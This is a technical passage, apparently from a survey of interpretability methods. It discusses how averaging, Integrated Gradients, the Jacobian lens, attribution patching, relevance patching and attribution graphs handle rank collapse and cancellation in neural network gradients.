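$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12(A + B) = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

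Each Jacobian has rank one, but their mean has rank two. Let the late layers compute one output as $3h_1 + h_2$ and another as $h_1 + 3h_2$. When both inputs are below ½, the gradients of the two outputs are $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, which differ only in scale. When both are above ½, the gradients are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, which again differ only in scale. The averages over one input of each kind are $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$, with a cosine of 0.6. The two outputs' gradients therefore differ in direction after averaging, although they do not at either input alone.

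More generally, suppose the early product has collapsed at each of $n$ inputs. At input $m$ it is close to $\sigma_m u_m v_m^T$, and the late layers send back a signal $s_m$. The average gradient is then

$$\bar g \approx \frac1n \sum_{m=1}^{n} \sigma_m \langle u_m, s_m\rangle\, v_m .$$

The late layers now set $n$ coefficients instead of one, although the directions $v_m$ still come from the early layers.

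Different directions $v_m$ are not enough to make the average gradients of two outputs point in different directions. Suppose that $h_1$ responds only to $x_1$ at one input and only to $x_2$ at another, while $h_2$ responds to nothing. The average gradients of the two outputs are $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, which are parallel because both Jacobians pass on only the part of the signal that reaches $h_1$. The average gradients can differ in direction only if the $u_m$ differ or the late signals change from one input to the next.

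Averaging can also remove a direction. Let $h_1 = 10|x_1|$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and let the output be $h_1 + h_2$. The gradient is $(10, 1)$ when $x_1$ is positive and $(-10, 1)$ when it is negative. The average over one input of each kind is $(0, 1)$, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero even though it has by far the larger effect. The mean Jacobian of $(h_1, h_2)$ has rank one, although each single Jacobian has rank two, and any late weight that multiplies only $h_1$ has no effect on the average gradient.

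If the directions at different inputs are unrelated, they gradually cancel as more inputs are averaged. The average of $n$ perpendicular unit vectors has length $1/\sqrt n$, while any component that all the gradients share keeps its full length. If the shared component is a tenth as long as each gradient, it is about as long as the rest of the average after 100 inputs and ten times as long after 10,000. If the shared component contains few directions, adding inputs can therefore raise the rank at first and later lower it.

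### SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* (2017) adds Gaussian noise to copies of an image and averages the gradient over them. It argues that the derivative may fluctuate sharply at small scales, so a local average is more meaningful than the gradient at a single point. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes the method as a Monte Carlo estimate of the gradient convolved with the noise distribution. Equivalently, SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the output function.

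For smooth functions, *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) expands SmoothGrad's averaged gradient into the plain gradient plus terms with higher derivatives. The first correction is half the noise variance times the sum of the gradient's second derivatives. A ReLU network isn't smooth. Its gradient is constant within each region of inputs that activate the same neurons, so if the noise stays within one region, SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient and is just as collapsed.

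In the two-input network, averaging separates the gradients for the two outputs only if the noise is strong enough to push inputs below ½. At the input $(1, 1)$, these gradients are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never pushes an input below ½, so both gradients stay the same. With a standard deviation of 0.5, $x_1$ falls below ½ in 16 percent of the copies and $x_2$ stays above ½ in 84 percent. The averages become $(0.48, 0.84)$ and $(0.16, 2.52)$, and their cosine drops from 1 to 0.90. Stronger noise would separate them further, but more of the copies would barely resemble the original image.

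In a deep network with shattered gradients, even weak noise can change the dominant direction. Much of the sum then cancels, leaving the part of the gradient that the noisy copies share. It is hard to predict whether that part depends on the late weights, but one could measure this with CSC by using the same two random signals in every noisy copy and averaging each over the copies before taking the cosine.

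### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients averages along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input $x$. It then multiplies by the distance each feature has moved:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt .$$

In the two-input network, the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ lies half in the region where only $h_1$ responds and half in the region where only $h_2$ does. The attributions for the two outputs are $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$, but for both outputs the gradient at $(1, 1)$ is nonzero only for the second input.

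This depends on the masks changing along the line. In a ReLU network without biases, they never change if the baseline is zero, because multiplying the input by a positive number scales every neuron's input equally and keeps its sign. Every point on the line then has the same Jacobian, so Integrated Gradients exactly equals gradient times input. Biases make the masks change, but they may not change enough to undo a collapse.

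### Why completeness does not protect direction

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, the rule that the attributions add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i a_i = S(x) - S(x') .$$

By the chain rule, the integrands sum to the derivative of $S$ along the line, so their integrals sum to the total change in $S$. In the two-input network, the first output rises from 0 to 2, and its attributions are 1.5 and 0.5.

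According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness grounds the meaning of the attributions' magnitude and sign. Late layers still control the magnitude and sign of an explanation after a collapse, so completeness does nothing to prevent one. To prove this, take any heatmap $w$ whose entries have a nonzero sum, and rescale it to

$$a = \frac{S(x) - S(x')}{\sum_j w_j}\, w .$$

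These attributions satisfy completeness for any $w$. Completeness is a single equation, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 attributions. If the output changes, completeness excludes only the directions whose entries sum to zero.

Some of the other common axioms don't help either. Suppose a method always assigns two thirds of the change in the output to the first input and one third to the second. This method satisfies completeness. It also satisfies linearity, which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of functions to be the same weighted sum of the individual functions' attributions. It satisfies implementation invariance too, because it uses only the function's values and not the network that computes them. The dummy axiom rules it out by requiring a score of zero for any input that has no effect on the function. But almost every pixel has some effect in a trained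 image classifier, so this axiom barely constrains the heatmap.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) studies complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features. For sufficiently rich model classes, these methods are not guaranteed to help a user identify spurious features better than random guessing.

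Conservation in relevance propagation has the same weakness as completeness. Although it applies at every layer, it only keeps the sum of the relevance vector constant. The z+ rule conserves this sum and still collapses.

Completeness distributes the change in output from a baseline, whereas relevance propagation distributes the output itself. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows why completeness needs the baseline. A constant function with value 5 ignores its inputs, so each input should receive zero attribution, but without a baseline the attributions would have to add up to 5. In relevance propagation, the biases absorb such constants.

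### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool that averages over unrelated texts instead of variations of one input. Their Jacobian lens translates a hidden vector in the middle of a language model into words. For each layer $\ell$, they compute the average Jacobian from that layer to the final one,

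$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, all source positions $t$ and all positions $t' \ge t$. The bar distinguishes this average from the Jacobian of a single layer. To read a hidden vector, they multiply it by $\bar J_\ell$, normalize the result and apply the unembedding matrix. The output is a ranked list of the words that the vector would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

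Apart from the final normalization, multiplying a row of the unembedding matrix by $\bar J_\ell$ gives the average backward signal at layer $\ell$ for that row's token. The lens is therefore a collection of averaged gradients, one for each token in the vocabulary, and it involves only the layers above $\ell$.

The readouts often contain intermediate results that the text does not mention. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence. As the model copied, the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". But readouts from roughly the first third of the model are generally noisy and hard to interpret.

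With only ten passages, the lens recovered intermediate concepts better than two older tools, the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more passages brought modest improvements. Ten passages contain more than a thousand source positions, so the lens still averages over many Jacobians. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, as if $\bar J_\ell$ were the identity matrix. The tuned lens trains a separate map for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

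### Growth and coherence

Ostrow and colleagues worked out in October 2026 which directions survive this average. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from a token's vector at layer $\ell$ to the final vector $\tau$ positions later. For a unit vector $v$ at layer $\ell$, they define three quantities:

$$a(v) = \mathbb E_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb E_c\|\mathbb E_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb E_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|\mathbb E_{c,\tau} K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb E_c\|\mathbb E_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|} .$$

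Growth is the average size of the response to a small change along $v$. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is 1 if the response points the same way at every later position and falls toward 0 if the responses cancel. It should be high for the topic of a document and low for the grammatical type of a word, which changes from word to word. Context coherence, $\rho_c$, similarly measures whether different texts give the same response.

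When the three are multiplied, the denominators cancel and leave $\|\bar J_\ell v\|$, with the average taken over later positions only. The largest singular value is therefore

$$\sigma_1(\bar J_\ell) = \max_{\|v\| = 1}\; a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

and each further singular direction maximizes the same product among the vectors perpendicular to the earlier ones. For a single Jacobian, the largest singular value depends on growth alone. Averaging multiplies growth by two factors between 0 and 1. A direction that grows tenfold, with a lag coherence of 0.5 and a context coherence of 0.1, gets a weight of 0.5. It ranks below a fully coherent direction that does not grow at all.

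Ostrow and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. They computed the lens from the middle layer to the last using 512 Wikipedia articles, and measured the three factors for its 50 strongest directions on other kinds of text, including news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, each factor declined steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. The lens directions were also more coherent than random ones. The directions of greatest variance in the hidden vectors also had high growth, and in Qwen3 14B they matched the lens directions on growth after the fifth direction.

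Part of this result follows from the definitions, because the product of the three factors has to decline on the text used to compute the lens. The tests also show that the order holds on new kinds of text and that growth alone does not produce it.

They also trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences with several hidden variables, whose growth and coherence they could set separately. When growth or lag coherence varied, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly all training runs. The results for context coherence were noisier. These experiments support the account of averaging, but the models are too shallow to provide evidence about collapse in deep networks.

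### A mean unlike any of its members

Ostrow and colleagues warn that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians that were averaged. In one of their examples, all matrices have the same rapidly decaying singular values and the same set of directions, but each matrix pairs the values with the directions in a different random order. If each singular value is half of the one before, each matrix has a participation ratio of about 1.7. With enough matrices, many more than there are dimensions, the average has equal singular values in all directions, so its participation ratio is the full dimension $d$.

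Another of their examples has two equally strong directions. One changes sign and cancels in the average, as in the example with $10|x_1|$, so the average has rank one even though no single Jacobian has collapsed.

Ostrow and colleagues also found this discrepancy in real models. They computed 768 Jacobians for each of the four models, and the singular values and directions of the mean differed from those of the individual matrices. A high or low rank of $\bar J_\ell$ therefore does not indicate the rank of the product behind a single prompt's gradient.

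### What the lens keeps about late layers

The average $\bar J_\ell$ depends on the weights above layer $\ell$, so replacing those weights generally changes the lens. However, the version that Gurnee and colleagues used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Changing the last layer's weights would therefore not change $\bar J_\ell$ in that version.

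Within the layers it covers, the lens mainly keeps effects that many contexts share. If a late circuit responds to a direction in only 1 percent of contexts, its contribution to the average is a hundredth of its strength in those contexts. If it pushes toward a word in half of the contexts and away from it in the other half, its contribution is zero. Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts to separate what a vector generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses that vector in a particular text.

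As a result, the Jacobian lens predicted the model's next token less well than either the logit lens or the tuned lens through most of the network. The shared effects are still real, because on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for that step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction found by either older lens.

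Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, provide further evidence that the average preserves differences between outputs. They sent the output directions of words for doubt and for certainty back through $\bar J_\ell$ and subtracted one group of results from the other. Pushing a model's hidden vectors along these directions made it hesitate even on simple questions, so the two groups still differed in a way that affected its behaviour.

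The average also gives unequal weight to different positions. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a token to itself or to the tokens just after it. Others involve a few positions that influence many positions or are influenced by many. Using only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the readouts.

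Other ways of averaging keep more of the effects that cancel in the standard lens. Ostrow and colleagues multiply each Jacobian by a factor that oscillates with the distance between positions, which brings out effects that alternate from token to token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which sorts hidden vectors into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each. It then combines the eight averages with positive or negative weights, fitted on tasks with a known intermediate step. A negative weight can keep opposite effects in two clusters from cancelling. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can't represent what the late layers do in a specific context.

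### Noisy readouts in early layers

One conjecture is that collapse explains why the first third of the layers gives poor readouts. The main evidence is that the lens directions of all tokens lie in a small subspace in those layers, then spread out to span most of the residual stream around 38 percent of the way through the model. A collapsed product would cause this pattern, since the signals from early layers have passed through the most matrices. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the effective ranks of the products fell most steeply in the early layers, which would fit this explanation.

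Petrowitsch and colleagues found similar evidence when they used lenses to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The Jacobian lens ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers. If $\bar J_\ell$ has a few dominant output directions, it would rank the same tokens highly even for very different hidden vectors. The J++-lens largely avoided the problem, but it changes both the averaging and the backward pass, so this result does not identify the cause.

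The small subspace could equally come from cancellation between contexts when the Jacobians are averaged. If the early-layer Jacobians share only a few directions, their mean has low rank even when each of them has high rank. The small subspace also doesn't fully explain the noise, because the logit lens uses the unembedding without any product of Jacobians and its early readouts are equally uninformative.

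Yan and colleagues offer another explanation. If the hidden vectors were Gaussian, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the final vectors from those at layer $\ell$. This approximation has errors because the late layers are not linear and the hidden vectors are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources were larger for earlier layers. Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption because the hidden vectors of transformers contain extreme outliers.

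Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the lens fails in early layers or whether those layers contain nothing it could translate into words. The post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives good evidence that the lens misses at least some content there. The post's modified lens keeps the averaging but replaces the gradient in the normalization steps and MLPs with relevance rules that freeze their nonlinear parts. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the original. The improvement was greater in larger models and absent in the smallest ones. In nearly all models, removing the modified lens's directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the original's.

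The post suggests that errors accumulate across layers during the backward pass, but it does not measure whether the modified matrices have a higher rank. Golden's detached Jacobians also freeze nonlinear parts and still had a low stable rank, so freezing those parts doesn't necessarily prevent collapse.

A direct test would compare the singular values of $\bar J_\ell$ in the first third of a model with those of the individual Jacobians in the average. If the individual Jacobians have low rank and similar dominant directions, collapse is a plausible cause of the small subspace. If they have high rank but their mean has low rank, Jacobians from different contexts have cancelled one another. Ostrow and colleagues made this comparison only for Jacobians that start in the middle layer, where the readouts are already clear.

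## Attribution to components and paths inside the model

A score for a component in layer $k$ uses the backward signal $s_k$, which has passed through only the $L-k$ layers above it. In a random ReLU network with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, the participation ratio of the product of those layers is about $4{,}096/(2(L-k)+1)$, which is 819 at layer 30, 124 at layer 16 and 63 at the input. In trained Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank also falls with distance from the output, so collapse is a much greater risk for the scores of early components than for those of late ones.

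The influence of a particular late weight on a component's attribution depends on the number of layers between them. If someone replaces the weights of layer 25, the altered signal crosses two unchanged layers to reach a neuron in layer 22, but 22 layers to reach a neuron in layer 2.

Suppose the signal has fully collapsed by layer $k$, so that $s_k = \alpha v$ and only the number $\alpha$ depends on the chosen output. The backward pass is linear, so every signal below layer $k$ is also scaled by $\alpha$. Switching the chosen output from "cat" to "dog" then multiplies the scores of all components up to layer $k$ by the same number. Their ranking by absolute score stays the same, but the ranking of later components can still change.

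### Patching and its linear estimate

Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment. Researchers run a language model on two prompts, for example one about which country Barcelona is in and one about which country Beijing is in. They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and record how much the output changes. The component can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, usually at one token position.

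Patching each component requires a separate forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons across the positions of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, Google DeepMind's language model. Patching them all would take a month at a thousand passes per second.

Neel Nanda proposed a fast estimate called attribution patching in 2022. Let $h$ be the component's activation on the original prompt, $h'$ its activation on the other prompt, and $m$ the measured output, such as the difference between the scores of two answers. The estimated effect is

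$$\hat I = (h' - h)^T\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial h} ,$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. For a component that writes to the residual stream in layer $k$, this gradient is the backward signal $s_k$. Two forward passes supply all the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, however many components there are.

### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution patching is exact for very small changes in activation, but real patches are often large. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways the estimate can miss an important component.

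Saturation happens where the model's response is flat at the original activation but not at the patched one. If a token attends to two others, each attention weight is a sigmoid of the difference $z$ between their logits. At $z = 6$ the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. A patch that moves $z$ to 0 lowers the weight by 0.498, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.015. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after them. This adds less computation than two forward passes.

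Cancellation happens when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is $-0.9$, the total is 0.1. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent then gives a total of 0.01, which is ten times too small. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking that layer's branch by replacing $I + G_l$ with $I$ in the chain. It then averages the absolute scores across passes. In one test, GradDrop corrected the scores of three badly underrated neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain its low score.

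AtP\* combines both fixes. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the other shortcuts tested, and AtP\* usually did better. These tests compared rankings, so they don't establish how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for curvature. For the saturated attention weight above, that term would raise the predicted drop from 0.015 to 0.059, still far below 0.498. Another method, Guided-AP, patches a few components exactly, uses the results to learn the systematic errors in the estimates, and corrects the estimates for the remaining components.

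Saturation and cancellation are separate from collapse, since both can occur in a network with a single layer above the component. Conversely, a collapsed gradient can correctly predict the effect of every small patch if the network transmits small changes along only one direction.

### Scores for edges

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Connections in a transformer are easy to define because each component adds its output to the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) expresses the vector that a layer reads as the exact sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore change what one component (the writer $u$) contributes to the input of a later one (the reader $v$) without changing its contribution to any other reader.

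Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of this change as

$$\hat I_{u\to v} = (h_u' - h_u)^T\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial r_v} ,$$

where $r_v$ is the vector that $v$ reads. The gradient goes back only as far as the reader, so exposure to collapse depends on the reader's depth and not the writer's. In a 32-layer model, the score of an edge from layer 2 to layer 30 uses a signal that has crossed only three layers. A score for the writer as a whole would use a signal that has crossed thirty.

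The Integrated Gradients version, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with the average gradient at points on a straight line between the two prompts. The most common form interpolates between the prompts' input embeddings and reruns the model at each point. This reduces saturation errors because some of the points lie where the response is steep. In the attention example, averaging the slope between $z = 6$ and $z = 0$ gives exactly the right drop of 0.498. Using more points takes more compute.

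### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. They treat the normalization scale as a constant and replace each activation function's slope with the ratio $f(z)/z$, as in the basic relevance rule. In models with gated MLPs, they also halve the signal at each gate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as running a replacement model with the same forward pass but a different backward pass. RelP requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

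The ratio helps because it equals the average slope between 0 and $z$, since $f(0) = 0$. At $z = -0.75$, GELU's slope is 0.0008, so the gradient predicts almost no change if a patch moves $z$ to 0. The output changes by 0.17, as the ratio predicts. For patches that move $z$ elsewhere, the ratio is only an approximation, but it is rarely as misleading as the gradient where the function is flat.

Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives another an object. The model has to name the recipient, and the second sentence of each pair swaps the two names. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching for six of the eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

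| Model | Layers | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
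| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |

RelP's advantage is largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, neither method agrees closely with patching.

In a second test, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP produced circuits about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses RelP as a drop-in replacement for the gradients in edge attribution patching and EAP-IG.

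### Whether depth explains the errors

The table shows little sign that attribution patching does worse in deeper models, as we would expect if long matrix products caused its errors. The two Pythia models have 6 and 24 layers but almost the same correlation for MLP outputs, and Gemma 2 2B does better than either.

In the GPT-2 models, the first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, and linear estimates of its effect are known to be unstable. One badly estimated layer with a large effect can sharply lower a correlation across all layers, so the very low correlations for GPT-2 may largely be due to this MLP. The backward signal also passes through more matrices to reach this MLP than to reach any other, but the signal in RelP passes through just as many, and RelP estimates this layer well.

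Nanda suspected that normalization caused much of attribution patching's error in the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this with a version of GPT-2 Small trained to work without normalization. Removing normalization did not make attribution patching consistently more accurate. RelP's success in the same model may therefore owe more to its rule for activation functions than to its rule for normalization, although Jafari and colleagues did not test the rules separately.

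Errors can even be larger in late layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation between the two methods across layers was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.097 in $\pi_{0.5}$, even after excluding instructions about direction, for which agreement was worse. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the attribution patching estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. The two prompts' activations may differ more in later layers, which would make the linear estimate less accurate even though the backward signal has passed through fewer matrices.

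None of these comparisons tests for collapse directly. Each prompt pair has a single measured output, so a method could score well even if it ranked early components the same way for every output. Activation patching would be a good reference for a stricter test, because one patched run gives the change in every output. The test could take several plausible next words and compare how much the component rankings differ between them under patching and under each backward method.

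### Circuit benchmarks

The main benchmark for circuits is *MIB* (2025). It keeps the $k$ components or edges with the highest scores, patches all others with activations from the second prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. If $m_k$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers with $k$ parts kept, and $n$ is the number of parts, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(k) = \frac{m_k - m_0}{m_n - m_0} .$$

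CPR, one of the two main metrics, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1 percent of the model to all of it. In the original comparison, attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over components did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods also helped, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions.

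*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reached first place with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method gives each component an adjustable score. At every training step, it picks a random circuit size, partly patches the components outside the circuit, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The first adjustment is closely related to attribution patching, but later ones use gradients from thousands of differently patched forward passes, which lets the method account for components that matter only in combination. It significantly outperformed activation patching of single components, which ignores such interactions.

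A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A higher score means that the circuit prefers the original answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because it leaves out components that oppose this answer. A CPR of 5.6 therefore does not mean that the circuits reproduce the model almost three times as well as the runner-up's. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw and propose a second metric based on whether the circuit still prefers the right answer. On that metric, their standard method was ahead of Integrated Gradients in some settings and slightly behind in others.

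They also found that weak gradient methods give different results from the best methods for MLPs but not for attention heads. AttnLRP, by contrast, gave rankings similar to those from activation patching and learned masks. This fits the results of Jafari and colleagues and again suggests that nonlinear MLPs cause more of the error than the length of the chain does.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid many of the nonlinear steps by replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparsely active features trained to reproduce the MLP outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With the largest transcoder in place of its MLPs, an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on half of the test prompts.

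To explain a given prompt, they add the transcoder's remaining errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features' activations. The edge from feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^T\, K_{\ell,\ell_t}\, e_t .$$

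Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes in layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $K_{\ell,\ell_t}$ carries a backward signal from layer $\ell_t$ to layer $\ell$ only through skip connections and frozen attention heads. An edge can therefore link features in distant layers without passing through any MLP between them. A long edge still involves a product of many matrices, and nobody seems to have measured how close these products come to rank one.

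Freezing the attention patterns leaves out why the model attends where it does. For example, when a text about visiting Aunt Sally repeats the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this prediction, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

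### The influence score

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To choose which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues compute each node's total influence on the output. They replace the edge weights with their absolute values, or set negative ones to zero, and then scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with targets as rows and sources as columns, the influence along all paths is

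$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The term $A^2$ covers paths with two edges, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. The sum is finite because edges run only forward through the model. A node's final score is its average influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. By default, the pruned graph keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the total influence.

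Absolute values prevent opposing paths from cancelling. Suppose a feature $s$ is the only input to two features $p$ and $q$. The output receives $+3$ from $p$, $-3$ from $q$ and $+1$ from an unrelated feature $t$, so its value is 1. Removing $s$ silences both $p$ and $q$ and leaves the output unchanged, whereas removing $t$ lowers it to 0. But the absolute inputs to the output add up to 7, so the influence of $s$ is

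$$\tfrac37 + \tfrac37 = \tfrac67 ,$$

while the influence of $t$ is only $\tfrac17$. If negative edges are set to zero instead, $s$ gets $\tfrac34$ and $t$ gets $\tfrac14$.

Using absolute values is sensible for pruning, because a reader of the graph would want to see that $s$ drives two opposing mechanisms, and the displayed edges keep their signs. But the score is misleading as a measure of net effect. It would be the same for a second output that received $-3$, $+3$ and $-1$ from these features, even though every feature that supports one output opposes the other.

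### Why short paths limit collapse

The matrix $A$ has no negative entries, and each row sums to one except the rows for nodes without inputs. Long products of such matrices usually approach rank one, as they do under the z+ rule, so influence scores could in principle become nearly the same for every output.

The score in $B$ for an output and an earlier node is the probability that a random walk backward from the output visits that node. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs with a probability equal to the scaled edge weight. Once two walks from different outputs meet at a shared node, their next steps have the same probabilities, and every step backward is another chance for them to meet.

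Attribution graphs limit this loss because their paths are short. On one prompt that asks for an analogy between capitals and countries, the average path from input to output had 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. If two walks had a 50 percent chance of merging at each step, the probability that they were still separate would be 20 percent after 2.3 steps, 8 percent after 3.7, and less than 1 in 100,000 after 17, the number of transcoder layers in the research model. The 50 percent rate is only an illustration, since the real rate depends on how many inputs the nodes share.

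Some of these short paths reflect how the model itself works. Wang compared the directions that attention heads write to with those that later heads read from, and found strong matches across many layers in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models. Other paths are short because the transcoder merges steps. For the Copenhagen analogy, the layer-by-layer version shows a seven-edge path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduces to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in sequence in the original model, the graph hides that sequence.

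Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence scores by switching off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the measured effect. Both quantities are unsigned, so this test cannot detect the problem with cancelling paths.

One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graph avoids long products of MLP Jacobians, but its approximation errors still accumulate with depth.

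### Rerunning the forward pass

Activation patching runs the patched activation forward through the actual late layers, including their nonlinearities, so there is no backward signal that could lose information about those layers. Any change in late weights that alters the model's response also alters the score. If the network reduces small changes to one direction, the effects of small patches will also be limited to that direction, but larger patches can have effects outside it.

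Path patching applies the same idea to connections. It changes what one component contributes to the input of a chosen later component, keeps the rest of that input unchanged, and reruns the layers that follow. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which form about 11,000 pairs of earlier and later components. Each pair requires a separate forward pass, and testing longer paths or separate token positions requires many more.

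Even exact patches can understate a component's role. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, patching one has no effect. Later components can also compensate for a patch, a behaviour known as self-repair. Arora and colleagues note that a complete account of $n$ components would require patching every subset, which takes $2^n$ passes, or over a million for 20 components.

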